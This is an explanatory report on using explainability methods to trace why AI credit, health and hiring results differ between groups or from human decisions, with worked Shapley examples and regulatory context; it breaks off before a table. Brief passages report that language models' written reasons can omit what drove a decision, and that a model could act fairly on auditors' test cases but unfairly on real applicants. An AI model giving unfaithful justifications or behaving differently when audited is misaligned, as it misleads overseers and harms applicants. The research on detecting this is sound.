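# Using explainability methods to find out why AI results differ between groups or from human decisions

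## What it takes to explain a difference in results

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score people, for instance on how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or how ill a patient will become. Most of these systems are models, which are formulas whose numbers a computer has tuned on records of past cases. Their results often differ on average between men and women, or between Black and White people, and in a single case they may differ from what an experienced professional would have decided. To look for the causes of these differences, researchers, regulators and the organisations that run the models use explainability methods, which are techniques for finding out how a model reaches its results.

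In this invented example, a lender's model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each application, using four inputs: income, existing debt, length of credit history and postcode. The lender approves every application that scores 60 or more. Last year 1,000 people from each of two groups applied, and the lender approved 700 from group A and 550 from group B. The group gap is the difference in average result between two groups, here 15 percentage points. Group membership is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts using in decisions. The lender keeps group membership out of the model but includes postcode, which is a proxy for it because most members of group B live in a few districts. A proxy is an input that is not a protected attribute but is statistically associated with one.

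Dana, an applicant from group B, scored 57 and was refused a loan. One loan officer reading the same file would have approved the loan, but another would have turned it down.

### Three questions

The lender now has three things to explain, each requiring different evidence: the 15-point gap, the disagreement between the model and an officer over Dana, and the disagreement between the two officers.

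A single model can produce the gap between the two groups even if it gives identical applications identical scores, because the groups may send in different applications. An investigator therefore has to compare the two groups' applications as well as what the model does with them.

When a model and an officer disagree, they have judged the same file differently. The officer may know something the model has no input for, such as a permanent job contract that Dana signed last week. The officer may also weigh the same facts differently, or care about keeping a customer as well as about repayment. In *Managers versus Machines* (2022), bank managers' final credit ratings differed substantially from those of the bank's scorecard. Fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' ratings with more than 95% accuracy, so the managers mostly followed a pattern. They relied mainly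 on financial figures, but also on qualitative judgements of how well the borrower ran its business, and some personal discretion remained.

Whether a model's result differs from a human's decision can depend on which of several similar models was used. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), two college admissions models that were similar in aggregate put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. An admissions officer who disagreed with one model might well have agreed with the other.

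People often disagree widely about the same case. In an article from the bank UBS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same case. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by four years on average. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, an audit at an insurance company found a median difference of 55% between the prices its underwriters set for identical policies, while senior executives had expected about 10%. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite research in which pathologists judged the same biopsy sample twice and their assessments correlated at only 0.61.

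*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes simple ways that loan officers can reach different decisions. One officer may set a lower threshold for "high" debt than another, apply a rule to medium debt that a colleague reserves for high debt, or misread a figure. Some of this variation is worth keeping because it can reflect different knowledge or moral views, but some is just inconsistency. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 643 people estimate apartment prices. Some then reviewed pairs of their own estimates that conflicted with most people's comparisons of the two apartments. Their revised estimates were more accurate and closer to one another than those of people who reviewed their estimates one at a time.

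Disagreement between humans is also a baseline for judging disagreement between a human and a model. Suppose the lender gives the same 100 files to both officers and they differ on 18. If a model differs from each officer on 20, that difference needs little explanation.

### Where a difference can come from

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her colleague finds that his model rates female job candidates lower than male ones, so he collects more records of women, but the gap stays the same. The smile detector had too few examples of women to learn from, whereas the hiring model had learned from biased human ratings, and the new records had the same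 bias. Similar gaps can need different remedies, so choosing a remedy requires knowing what caused the gap.

Results may differ because the groups' inputs really differ. Group B's applicants may have lower incomes or more debt, for example. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined confidential records of US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants, but Black applicants' average credit score was also over 40 points lower. After adjustment for such risk factors and for the recommendations of government underwriting software, which is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, a difference of 2 percentage points remained. Even that may overstate unequal treatment, because the difference was close to zero at the least strict lenders and grew with strictness,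 as one would expect if strict lenders were reacting to risks that the data did not record.

**Errors and gaps in the inputs.** Dana may have repaid a small lender for years without the payments ever reaching her credit file. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used US credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. To find out whether the scoring model or the data caused this, they trained a separate model for each group and tried giving disadvantaged groups more influence in training, but neither change helped much. Sparse files and other features of the credit records accounted for roughly half of the difference in predictive power. Less precise scores make it harder to tell good borrowers from bad ones. Blattner and Nelson estimate, from a simulation of lenders' choices, that equally precise scores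 would cut the disparity in approvals by about half.

Results can differ between groups because of the weight the model gives an input. A short credit history may be a strong warning sign in group A but a weak one in group B, where many people arrived in the country recently. A model that gives it the same weight for everyone will then misjudge group B. Suresh and Guttag give a medical example. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well.

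**The choice of label.** The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from what its users care about. The lender cares about willingness and ability to repay, but its label might be "missed a payment within two years", which also includes people whose bank made an error. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined US health care software that selected patients for a programme of extra care without using race as an input. Among patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The label caused this difference because the software predicted medical spending, and Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To test this, the researchers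 trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

A gap in approval rates depends on both the model and the cut-off. If many applicants from group B score between 55 and 60, the lender can narrow the gap by lowering the cut-off to 55, without changing the model. The gap in average scores may be much smaller or larger than the gap in approvals.

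The way people use a model's output can change the gap between groups. If officers overturn rejections of borderline applicants more often for group A than for group B, they will widen a gap that was narrow in the model's output. In the hospital case, doctors had a say over which patients joined the programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends Suresh and Guttag's list to nine sources and includes the operator who treats the machine's rejection as final.

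Several of these sources can be at work in the same system.

### Measuring, explaining and judging

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that many of their claims were vague about what explanations do for fairness. The survey distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse: reporting unfairness, analysing where it comes from, and a human judging that something is unfair.

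Measuring a gap requires results and group membership, but no explainability method. The lender, for example, counted approvals. The size of the gap depends on the measure chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score from the hospital software had roughly equal later costs, so by that standard one could call the software unbiased. When they compared the scores with illness instead, the software was badly skewed.

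Explaining a gap means tracing it to the sources above, usually by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) does this for explanations that language models write about decisions. It first establishes that the explanations differ between groups, then separates the effects of people's other characteristics, of disclosing the protected attribute, and of the attribute's particular value. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, applies two probes to any group with a gap. One replaces the group's proxies with values typical of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. The other checks whether the predictions differ from the recorded outcomes by more in that group than elsewhere. The method compares both results with a control that has no built-in disparity, then attributes the gap either to the model or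 to errors in the labels. It always chooses exactly one, even when the gap has mixed causes. In practice, a lender would also struggle to find a control without built-in disparity.

Measurement alone cannot determine whether a gap is fair; that also requires a standard of fairness. Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination as treating applicants with the same observed risk factors differently, which lawyers call disparate treatment. By that definition, they found little. They add that the risk factors themselves partly reflect discrimination elsewhere, for example in the labour market, and that stricter rules can fall harder on minority applicants even when a lender applies them to everyone. Attributing a gap to credit scores therefore makes a claim about its cause but leaves open whether it is fair. Anyone judging the gap must also choose among statistical definitions of fairness, because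 several popular ones cannot all hold at once when the true repayment rate differs between groups.

Many of the articles that Deck and colleagues reviewed check whether a model relies on the protected attribute, and treat low reliance as a good sign. Low reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal results. The invented lender's model produces a gap of 15 points without access to group membership. Using the attribute can also make a decision fairer. If richer students can pay for coaching and retake an admissions test, the same mark may mean different things in different groups, and a model that is given group membership can adjust for this.

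### The families of method

A **feature attribution** assigns each input a share of the model's output. For Dana, it might start from the average score of 65, subtract 10 for her short credit history and 2 for debt, add 4 for income, and assign nothing to postcode, which gives her 57. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the common idea that an input matters if removing or altering it changes the output. The Shapley value, a popular version, averages a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added. Comparing attributions across groups can help explain the group gap, and they can help explain a disagreement with an officer if she can say what counted for her. Attributions become unreliable when inputs are correlated. If postcode and credit history are correlated, for example,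 the method has to divide their shared effect between them somehow, and the division may hide a proxy.

A **surrogate model** is a simple model that an investigator fits to imitate a complex one and reads instead. The lender's surrogate might be a tree of three yes-or-no questions. Its value depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the complex model does. A tree that reproduces 95% of the decisions on group A and 80% of those on group B is less trustworthy for group B, where the lender needs it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that this can happen when a minority's applications are thinly spread through the data. A directly readable model, such as a table of points for income and debt, avoids the problem because the model is its own explanation. Investigators can also fit simple models to human decisions,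 so this family of methods can address all three questions.

A **paired test** gives a system two inputs that differ in one characteristic and compares the results. The lender could resubmit Dana's file with a postcode from a group A district. If her score rises from 57 to 61, she was refused the loan because of her postcode. The test needs no access to the model's internals and works equally well on loan officers. If her score doesn't change, however, that doesn't prove that where she lives had no effect. Deck and colleagues point out that changing one characteristic while keeping the others fixed ignores how they are related. Dana's short credit history may itself be related to where she lives.

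For images, an attribution is a **heatmap**, or saliency map, which marks the regions that most influenced the output. If the lender's model also used photographs of the house that Dana offers as security, a heatmap might highlight the roof, but it would not show whether the roof's shape, colour or state of repair mattered. Heatmaps are mostly useful when a model's output differs from the judgement of an expert who has looked at the same picture.

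**Influence functions** estimate how much a prediction would change if the model were retrained without a particular past case. Dana's low score, for example, might rest on a few dozen defaults from a single branch that closed years ago. The technique helps explain gaps that come from bad labels or unrepresentative records, and it requires access to the training data.

Investigators can ask a language model, which produces text, for **its reasons**. The model may also write out reasoning before or with its answer, known as a chain of thought. These texts are easy to obtain and read, and investigators can compare them with an officer's own notes. However, they may not report what drove the decision, and experiments have found cases where they omitted causes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the justifications that models including Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B gave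 in May 2026 for cases that differed in a person's demographic group. As a reference, the study asked the same model to justify the opposite decision in the identical case. The models did so in 396 of 400 comparisons, and the other four failed because of technical errors. Since a model can justify either decision on request, its justification for one is weak evidence of what caused that decision.

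Researchers can study a model's **activations**, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. If the lender used a language model to read application letters, researchers could test whether its activations reveal an applicant's group even when the letter never mentions it. A positive result would show only that the information is present. To test whether the information affects the recommendation, they can change the activations along a chosen direction, which is called steering, and see what the model then recommends. A sparse autoencoder helps find such directions. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, which people then try to name. These methods require access to the network itself. They address how a model produces a gap and can't be applied to officers' decisions.

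Popoola and Sheppard argue that any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. The unfair model behaves fairly on the auditor's test cases but unfairly on real applicants. They establish that such models can exist, but not that ordinary lenders use them. This limit matters most when the organisation under audit has something to hide and controls the auditor's access.

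### Why one refusal cannot reveal a gap

An accurate explanation of Dana's score is that her credit history is short and that three more years of history would have raised it to 60. An applicant from group A with the same file would have received the same score and explanation, and nothing in that explanation concerns the groups.

Suppose the lender's model refuses exactly those applicants who have a short credit history, 300 of the thousand in group A and 450 of the thousand in group B. Suppose the lender uses the same model in a second town, where 375 of the thousand applicants in each group have short histories. Both towns then have 750 short histories among 2,000 applicants. If the pooled applications are also the same in every other respect, Dana's attribution is identical in both towns, because she is compared with the same average. Yet the groups' refusal rates differ by 15 percentage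 points in the first town and are equal in the second. The gap depends on how short histories are distributed between the groups, and a single applicant's file contains no information about that.

Reading more files one at a time does not solve this by itself. Balkır and colleagues observe that most explanation methods for language-processing models require the user to choose which cases to examine. She therefore has to suspect a particular bias before she can look for it, and she cannot easily tell how far a striking example generalises. Equal approval rates can also mislead by hiding unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants, alike except for their protected group, who both get the loan, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Only a comparison of their explanations would reveal this. To explain the lender's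 15-point difference, an investigator has to compute attributions for all 2,000 applicants and compare the two groups' averages.

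## Lending: dividing an approval gap among the features of a model

An investigator needs a rule for dividing one applicant's score among the model's inputs before dividing the lender's gap among them. Most studies of lending use the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share a team's earnings among its players. Applied to a model, it treats the inputs as players and the output as their earnings.

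The calculation adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The order can affect how much each input adds. Suppose a model gives 10 extra points to people who have both a high income and a clean payment record, and we compare an applicant who has both with someone who has neither. If income comes first, it adds nothing, and the clean record then adds 10. In the other order, income adds the 10 points. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each input gets 5.

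### From one score to a group gap

In the notation of Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

M is the number of inputs, and M! is the number of orders in which they can be added. R is one of those orders, and S_R is the set of inputs that come before input i in R. The function v gives the score you would expect from the model if you knew only the inputs in the set.

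In any one order, the steps lead from the average score of all applicants to this applicant's actual score, so they add up to the difference between the two. The averages over all orders add up to the same difference:

score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Averaging this equation over the applicants in group A and subtracting its average over group B gives the group gap. The average score in the equation is the same constant for every applicant, so it cancels. The group gap therefore equals the gap in average φ₁ plus the gap in average φ₂, and so on through the remaining attributions.

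Take an invented model with three inputs on standardised scales, where tenure is the time an applicant has spent in the current job:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.6 × late payments + 0.2 × tenure

In a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the simplest version of an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value for that input and the average value. The input's contribution to the gap is then its weight times the difference between the two groups' means for that input.

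| Input | Weight | Mean in group A | Mean in group B | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Late payments | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.30 |
| Tenure | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.20 |
| Average score | | 0.34 | 0.04 | +0.30 |

Group A's higher income and fewer late payments widen the gap, and group B's longer tenure narrows it. The contributions of income and tenure cancel exactly, so the total gap equals the contribution of late payments. If the lender dropped tenure from the formula and kept the other weights the same, the gap would grow from 0.30 to 0.50.

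Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) point out in *Shapley meets Rawls* that an input's contributions within each group matter when choosing a remedy. If income raises the approval rates of both men and women, but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by approving fewer people of both sexes. Reducing the role of marital status would narrow the gap and help women if it raises men's approvals and lowers women's. They also derive a test of whether an input's contribution differs between groups by more than chance would explain. They tried it on US census data on income, using the Shapley value and four related rules for dividing a total. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours counted against women and marital status counted against men.

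The equation concerns average scores, while an approval depends on whether a score clears the cut-off. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) contains an example where this matters. The score is x₁ − x₂, and each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one group, everyone's two inputs are equal, so they all score 0. In the other, the inputs differ, so half the members score 1 and half score −1. Both groups average 0, and each input's attributions have the same distribution in both. Yet a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. An investigator can explain this gap by attributing the approval itself, counted as 1 or 0, instead of the score. Each input then accounts for 25 of the 50 percentage points.

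### Cancellation

In the three-input example, the contributions add up to 0.70 ignoring their signs, but the gap is only 0.30. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a cancellation ratio, which is one minus the size of the gap divided by the sum of the sizes of the contributions. In the example, the ratio is 1 − 0.30/0.70, or 0.57. A ratio of 0 means that nothing cancels, and a ratio near 1 means that large contributions in opposite directions nearly cancel, leaving a small gap.

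They measured the ratio in models that classify medical images. One set of models was for detecting malignant skin lesions, with patients grouped by sex, and the other was for detecting glaucoma in eye scans, with patients grouped by race. Each model converts an image into a long list of numbers, and its final layer computes a weighted sum of them, just as the lender's formula does with income and tenure. They compared the groups among patients with the same true diagnosis.

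Developers can train a model to keep its output gap small by adding a penalty for the gap. Özbulak and colleagues tried three existing penalties and, among the resulting models that stayed accurate, examined those with the smallest gaps in error rates. The cancellation ratios were between 0.63 and 0.83, so most of the differences in contributions remained and offset one another. Adding a penalty on these differences lowered the ratios to between 0.29 and 0.46. The gap in error rates also shrank by 9% to 39%, with almost no change in accuracy.

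That last improvement may come partly from how the methods were compared. The study trained 960 models, with 25 settings for each combined method but only five for each existing one, and it picked the best setting after seeing the results. The division behind the ratio is also exact only when the final layer is a simple weighted sum. The numbers in that layer are unlabelled, so a doctor cannot tell from a high ratio whether the offsetting differences come from skin colour, the camera or the disease.

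### Simulated loans with planted errors

With real loans, nobody knows for certain what caused a gap, so it is hard to check whether a decomposition has found the cause. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the popular Shapley-value program SHAP, therefore uses 10,000 simulated applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden traits, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine how good a customer each applicant is, and the worst 40% default. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex has no influence on who defaults, so any gap between men and women must come from an error.

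The tutorial then plants errors in the data, trains a new model each time and divides the gap in predicted risk among the inputs.

| Planted error | Women's average predicted risk | Where the gap appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Same as men's | Nowhere |
| Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| Women's defaults under-recorded | Same as men's | Nowhere |
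| Women's defaults under-recorded, and the model also has a "brand X purchase score" that is correlated with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
| As in the row above, with women's job history also under-reported | About the same as men's | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |

When the error is in an input, the gap appears under that input. The last row also shows how cancellation can hurt individuals. Men and women have about the same average risk, but a woman who does not shop at brand X gets a worse credit score than she should, because her job history counts against her and nothing offsets it.

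Errors in the label are harder to find. When the records show 30% of women defaulting instead of the true 40%, the model underestimates everyone's risk a little, but there is no gap to divide because none of the four inputs is correlated with sex. Once the purchase score is added, the model can use it to reproduce the error in the label. The gap then appears under the purchase score, even though that input contains no error, and an investigator who relied on the chart alone would try to correct the wrong data.

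To tell the two kinds of error apart, the tutorial adds sex to the model as an input, purely for diagnosis. In the simulation, the purchase score's entire share of the gap then moves to sex, while job history's share stays the same. The tutorial concludes that the purchase score's share came from error in the label and job history's from error in the input. This works because men and women default equally often in the simulation. With real borrowers, sex might instead reflect a true difference in repayment, and the chart would look the same.

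Reported income is similarly ambiguous. The gap would appear under income in the same way whether women really earned less or their income was under-reported. According to the tutorial, the attributions cannot separate these cases, so the lender would need outside evidence, such as payslips or tax records.

### Race in 157,269 mortgage applications

Giudici and Neelakantan applied Shapley values to real decisions in *Shapley values and fairness* (2024). They describe their data as 157,269 personal lending decisions, but the records are mortgage applications made in New York in 2017, which lenders disclosed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They count an application as declined if it met the requirements of the government-backed mortgage agencies and the lender then turned it down. That happened to about 6% of the applications. About 8% of the applicants were Black and the rest were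 White.

Giudici and Neelakantan trained models to predict these refusals from race, gender, income, the amount, purpose and type of the loan, and the lender's priority if the borrower defaults. They compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They then repeated this separately for loans above and below the median amount. The table gives race's share of the total attribution in each model.

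| Model | All loans | Larger loans | Smaller loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 34% | 43% | 13% |
| Random forest | 3% | 91% | 1% |

In the random forest for all loans, race was the least important of the seven inputs, but among larger loans it mattered more than the other six combined. Giudici and Neelakantan call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. They found no paradox in logistic regression, where race ranked first both overall and among larger loans. They conclude that fairness checks should cover subgroups as well as the total.

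That advice is sensible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. Simpson's paradox normally concerns one set of results divided in two ways. Here each cell of the table comes from a separately trained model, so the jump from 3% to 91% may partly reflect how each forest happened to fit its data. The statistical test does not strengthen the evidence, because it compares the rankings of only six inputs, and the paper treats nearly the same result as a significant difference for logistic regression but not for the random forest.

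The shares are also weaker evidence of discrimination than the paper suggests. The 34% is race's share of the attribution, which does not measure the size or direction of the gap in refusals, though the paper interprets it as race "explaining" 34% of the declined loans. The inputs include no credit score, so race may stand in for the difference in credit scores that Bhutta and colleagues found, which lenders could see. Attributions also describe a particular model, which may have captured the lenders' reasoning well or badly. Race's share was 34% in one model and 3% in the other, though both were trained on the same decisions.

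### Should an unused attribute get any credit?

Race was an input to those models, whereas lenders usually leave protected attributes out. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it to remove the influence of sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The retrained model relied more on marital status and on the person's relationship to others in the household, which were proxies for sex. Their method divides the gap itself among the features, so the shares still had to add up to 0.184 and the retraining could not hide the remaining gap.

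Researchers disagree about whether sex should get any credit in such a model. The dispute is over how to define v, the function in the Shapley formula that gives the expected score when only some of the inputs are known. The interventional (or marginal) version fills in the unknown inputs with values from randomly chosen applicants. The conditional (or observational) version uses values from applicants who match the applicant being scored on the known inputs.

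A model that uses only postcode shows the difference. It gives 70 points to applicants from the north of a city and 50 to those from the south. Groups A and B are the same size, but 90% of group A live in the north and 90% of group B live in the south. The expected scores for an applicant from group B who lives in the south are as follows.

| Known about the applicant | Interventional | Conditional |
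| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Group only | 60 | 52 |
| Postcode only | 50 | 50 |
| Group and postcode | 50 | 50 |

In the interventional column, learning the group never changes the expected score, so group membership gets 0 and postcode gets −10. In the conditional column, learning the group first lowers the expected score by 8, because most of group B live in the south. Learning the group after the postcode changes nothing, so membership gets the average of −8 and 0, which is −4, and postcode gets the remaining −6.

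The same split applies to the gap between groups. Group A averages 68 points and group B averages 52, a gap of 16. The interventional version assigns all 16 points to postcode, while the conditional version assigns 8 to postcode and 8 to group membership, which is not an input to the model.

Supporters of the interventional version want an explanation to include only the inputs the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises an argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on a model of loan default trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional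 ranking. For some applicants, following the conditional ranking meant changing inputs that had little or no effect on the model.

The argument against the interventional version is that it makes up people who could not exist. If age and length of credit history are both inputs, filling in values at random will produce 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit history, and the attribution will depend on how the model scores them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argue that this can produce implausibly large attributions when inputs are highly correlated. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated inputs in which many of the made-up cases fall where the model had little or no training data.

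Supporters of the conditional version can also point to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods to exclude Black residents. An explanation that credited only postcode would not have shown the role of race in such a policy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses redlining to explain why some researchers want to credit an input that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues used health data to train a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

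That credit is a poor measure of how strong a proxy is, though. In the postcode example, the conditional version would give group membership exactly half of the gap whether the two groups were almost entirely segregated by postcode or only slightly segregated. The division also depends on which unused attributes the investigator lists. Chen and colleagues themselves note that a more direct way to find proxies is to check which inputs are correlated with the protected attribute. The conditional version is also much harder to compute, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), because it requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together.

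Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. The interventional version is "true to the model", which suits a borrower who wants to know what to change, while the conditional version is "true to the data", which suits research into the real-world relationships behind the data. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional version found more of those 40 genes. The interventional version, together with a separate check for proxies, is the safer default for explaining a lender's approval gap. A nonzero share for race under the conditional version is not evidence that the model uses race.

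### Causal accounts of a gap

Neither version explains why most of group B live in the south. Suppose group membership influences where people live, for instance through past discrimination in housing, and nothing else connects the two. A causal account would then attribute all 16 points of the gap to group membership, acting through postcode. For the same model and data, the share attributed to membership can therefore be 0, 8 or 16 points, depending on the question.

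*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) describes ExDis, a system that searches data for causal explanations of a gap between two groups. The user supplies the outcome, the two groups and a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences. The user also separates variables that people cannot change, such as ethnicity, from those that could change, such as work experience. ExDis uses the unchangeable variables to find subpopulations that cover at least 5% of the records. In each subpopulation, it estimates how much a changeable factor raises or lowers the outcome for each group, after adjusting for other influences in the graph. It reports up to five subpopulations where this effect differs most between the groups, and limits how much they overlap.

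One test of ExDis used a survey of 47,702 software workers, in which data and business analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers $96,000. Among White respondents aged 25 to 34, ExDis estimated that having six to eight years of professional coding experience raised pay by about $44,000 for analysts but only $10,600 for developers. Decomposing the average gap would not reveal a difference confined to one part of the population like this. Blau and colleagues tested ExDis on surveys of pay, health insurance and nervousness, but not on loans or on a model's outputs. A lender might use ExDis to check whether opening a first credit account raises scores less for young applicants in group B than for those in group A.

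The argument for causal analysis is that a lender who wants to close a gap needs to know what would change it. Attributions only divide the gap among the model's inputs, so they cannot show whether low reported income comes from bad records, low pay or discrimination by employers. On the other hand, attribution needs only the model and its data, and its shares add up to the gap. The effects ExDis estimates do not add up to the gap, and their accuracy depends on the causal graph used. Blau and colleagues obtained broadly similar explanations from four different graphs, but this does not show that any of the graphs is correct.

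The highest-scoring explanation in the pay survey shows how inaccurate such estimates can be. Among White heterosexual respondents whose parents had attended secondary school, hoping to become a manager within five years appeared to raise analysts' pay by $154,000, which is more than the $130,000 that analysts in this group earned on average. It seems more likely that well-paid people expect promotion, or that a few very high salaries distorted the estimate, than that this hope raises pay so much.

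### The reasons a refused applicant receives

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to obtain them, but those reasons concern the individual applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, amended it with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. The changes listed in the rule include disparate impact but not the notices. The National Consumer Law Center describes disparate impact as liability for practices that look neutral but adversely affect people based on protected status. The lender's postcode model may be an example. The CFPB asserts in the rule that the Act does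 not cover disparate impact, and Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will stop using such statistical analyses under the Act. The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged (KPMG, 2026), so mortgage lenders in particular still have reason to measure their gaps.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that significantly affects them on a high-risk AI system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the lender, as the organisation using the system, must provide the explanation even when a human took part in the decision.

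Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed other parts of the Act on which the right depends. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these systems include those that decide on access to essential services. Credit scoring belongs to that category. As of December 2026, the right formally applies, but a refused borrower probably cannot rely on it for another year.

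Neither law requires the lender to tell an applicant how the groups compare. In the three-input example, suppose the groups are equally large and an applicant's figures match group B's averages. Compared with the average of all applicants, this applicant loses 0.15 points for late payments and 0.10 for income, and gains 0.10 for tenure. A notice would list late payments and income as the reasons and, like the explanation of Dana's score, would contain nothing about the groups.

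Even someone who collected every notice and knew each recipient's group could not reconstruct the gap. Only refused applicants receive notices, which list only the factors that counted against the applicant, so they omit the long tenure that raised many group B scores. The lender has the full records, but to compare the groups it also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. For organisations that use AI systems, Regulation 2026/1744 makes it easier to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. A lender may therefore be able to make the comparison, but Article 86 does not oblige it to show the applicant the result.

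## Benchmark tests of explanations as detectors of bias

Researchers can check attributions on simulated loans against the errors they planted. With real data, they need some other measure of bias.

### Identity words in hate-speech detectors

Websites use language models to find hateful comments. A biased model might mark a harmless comment about Muslims as hateful but let the same comment about Christians pass. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feature attributions can identify the comments where this happens.

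They measured the bias on each comment with a paired test, replacing the word that identified a group with the word for another group and recording how far the probability of the model's original verdict moved. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a comment about Muslims is hateful, and the probability falls to 58% when the comment is about Christians and 66% when it is about Jews. The swapped versions average 62%, so the bias is 8 percentage points. The tests covered race, gender and religion, and left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment hateful.

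For the same comments, they computed an attribution score for each word and took the identity word's score as the model's reliance on it. If a comment had several identity words, they used the largest absolute score. A method is good at detecting bias if reliance is high where the swap changes the output a lot and low where it does not. The method's grade is the correlation between reliance and bias, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match.

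Wang and colleagues compared 14 variants of common methods. Occlusion removes a word and records the change in the output. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. Attention methods use the weights with which the model combines information from different words, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the researchers trained on labelled comments, and two small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, which they simply asked for a verdict. These are some of the correlations for race, as of September 2025:

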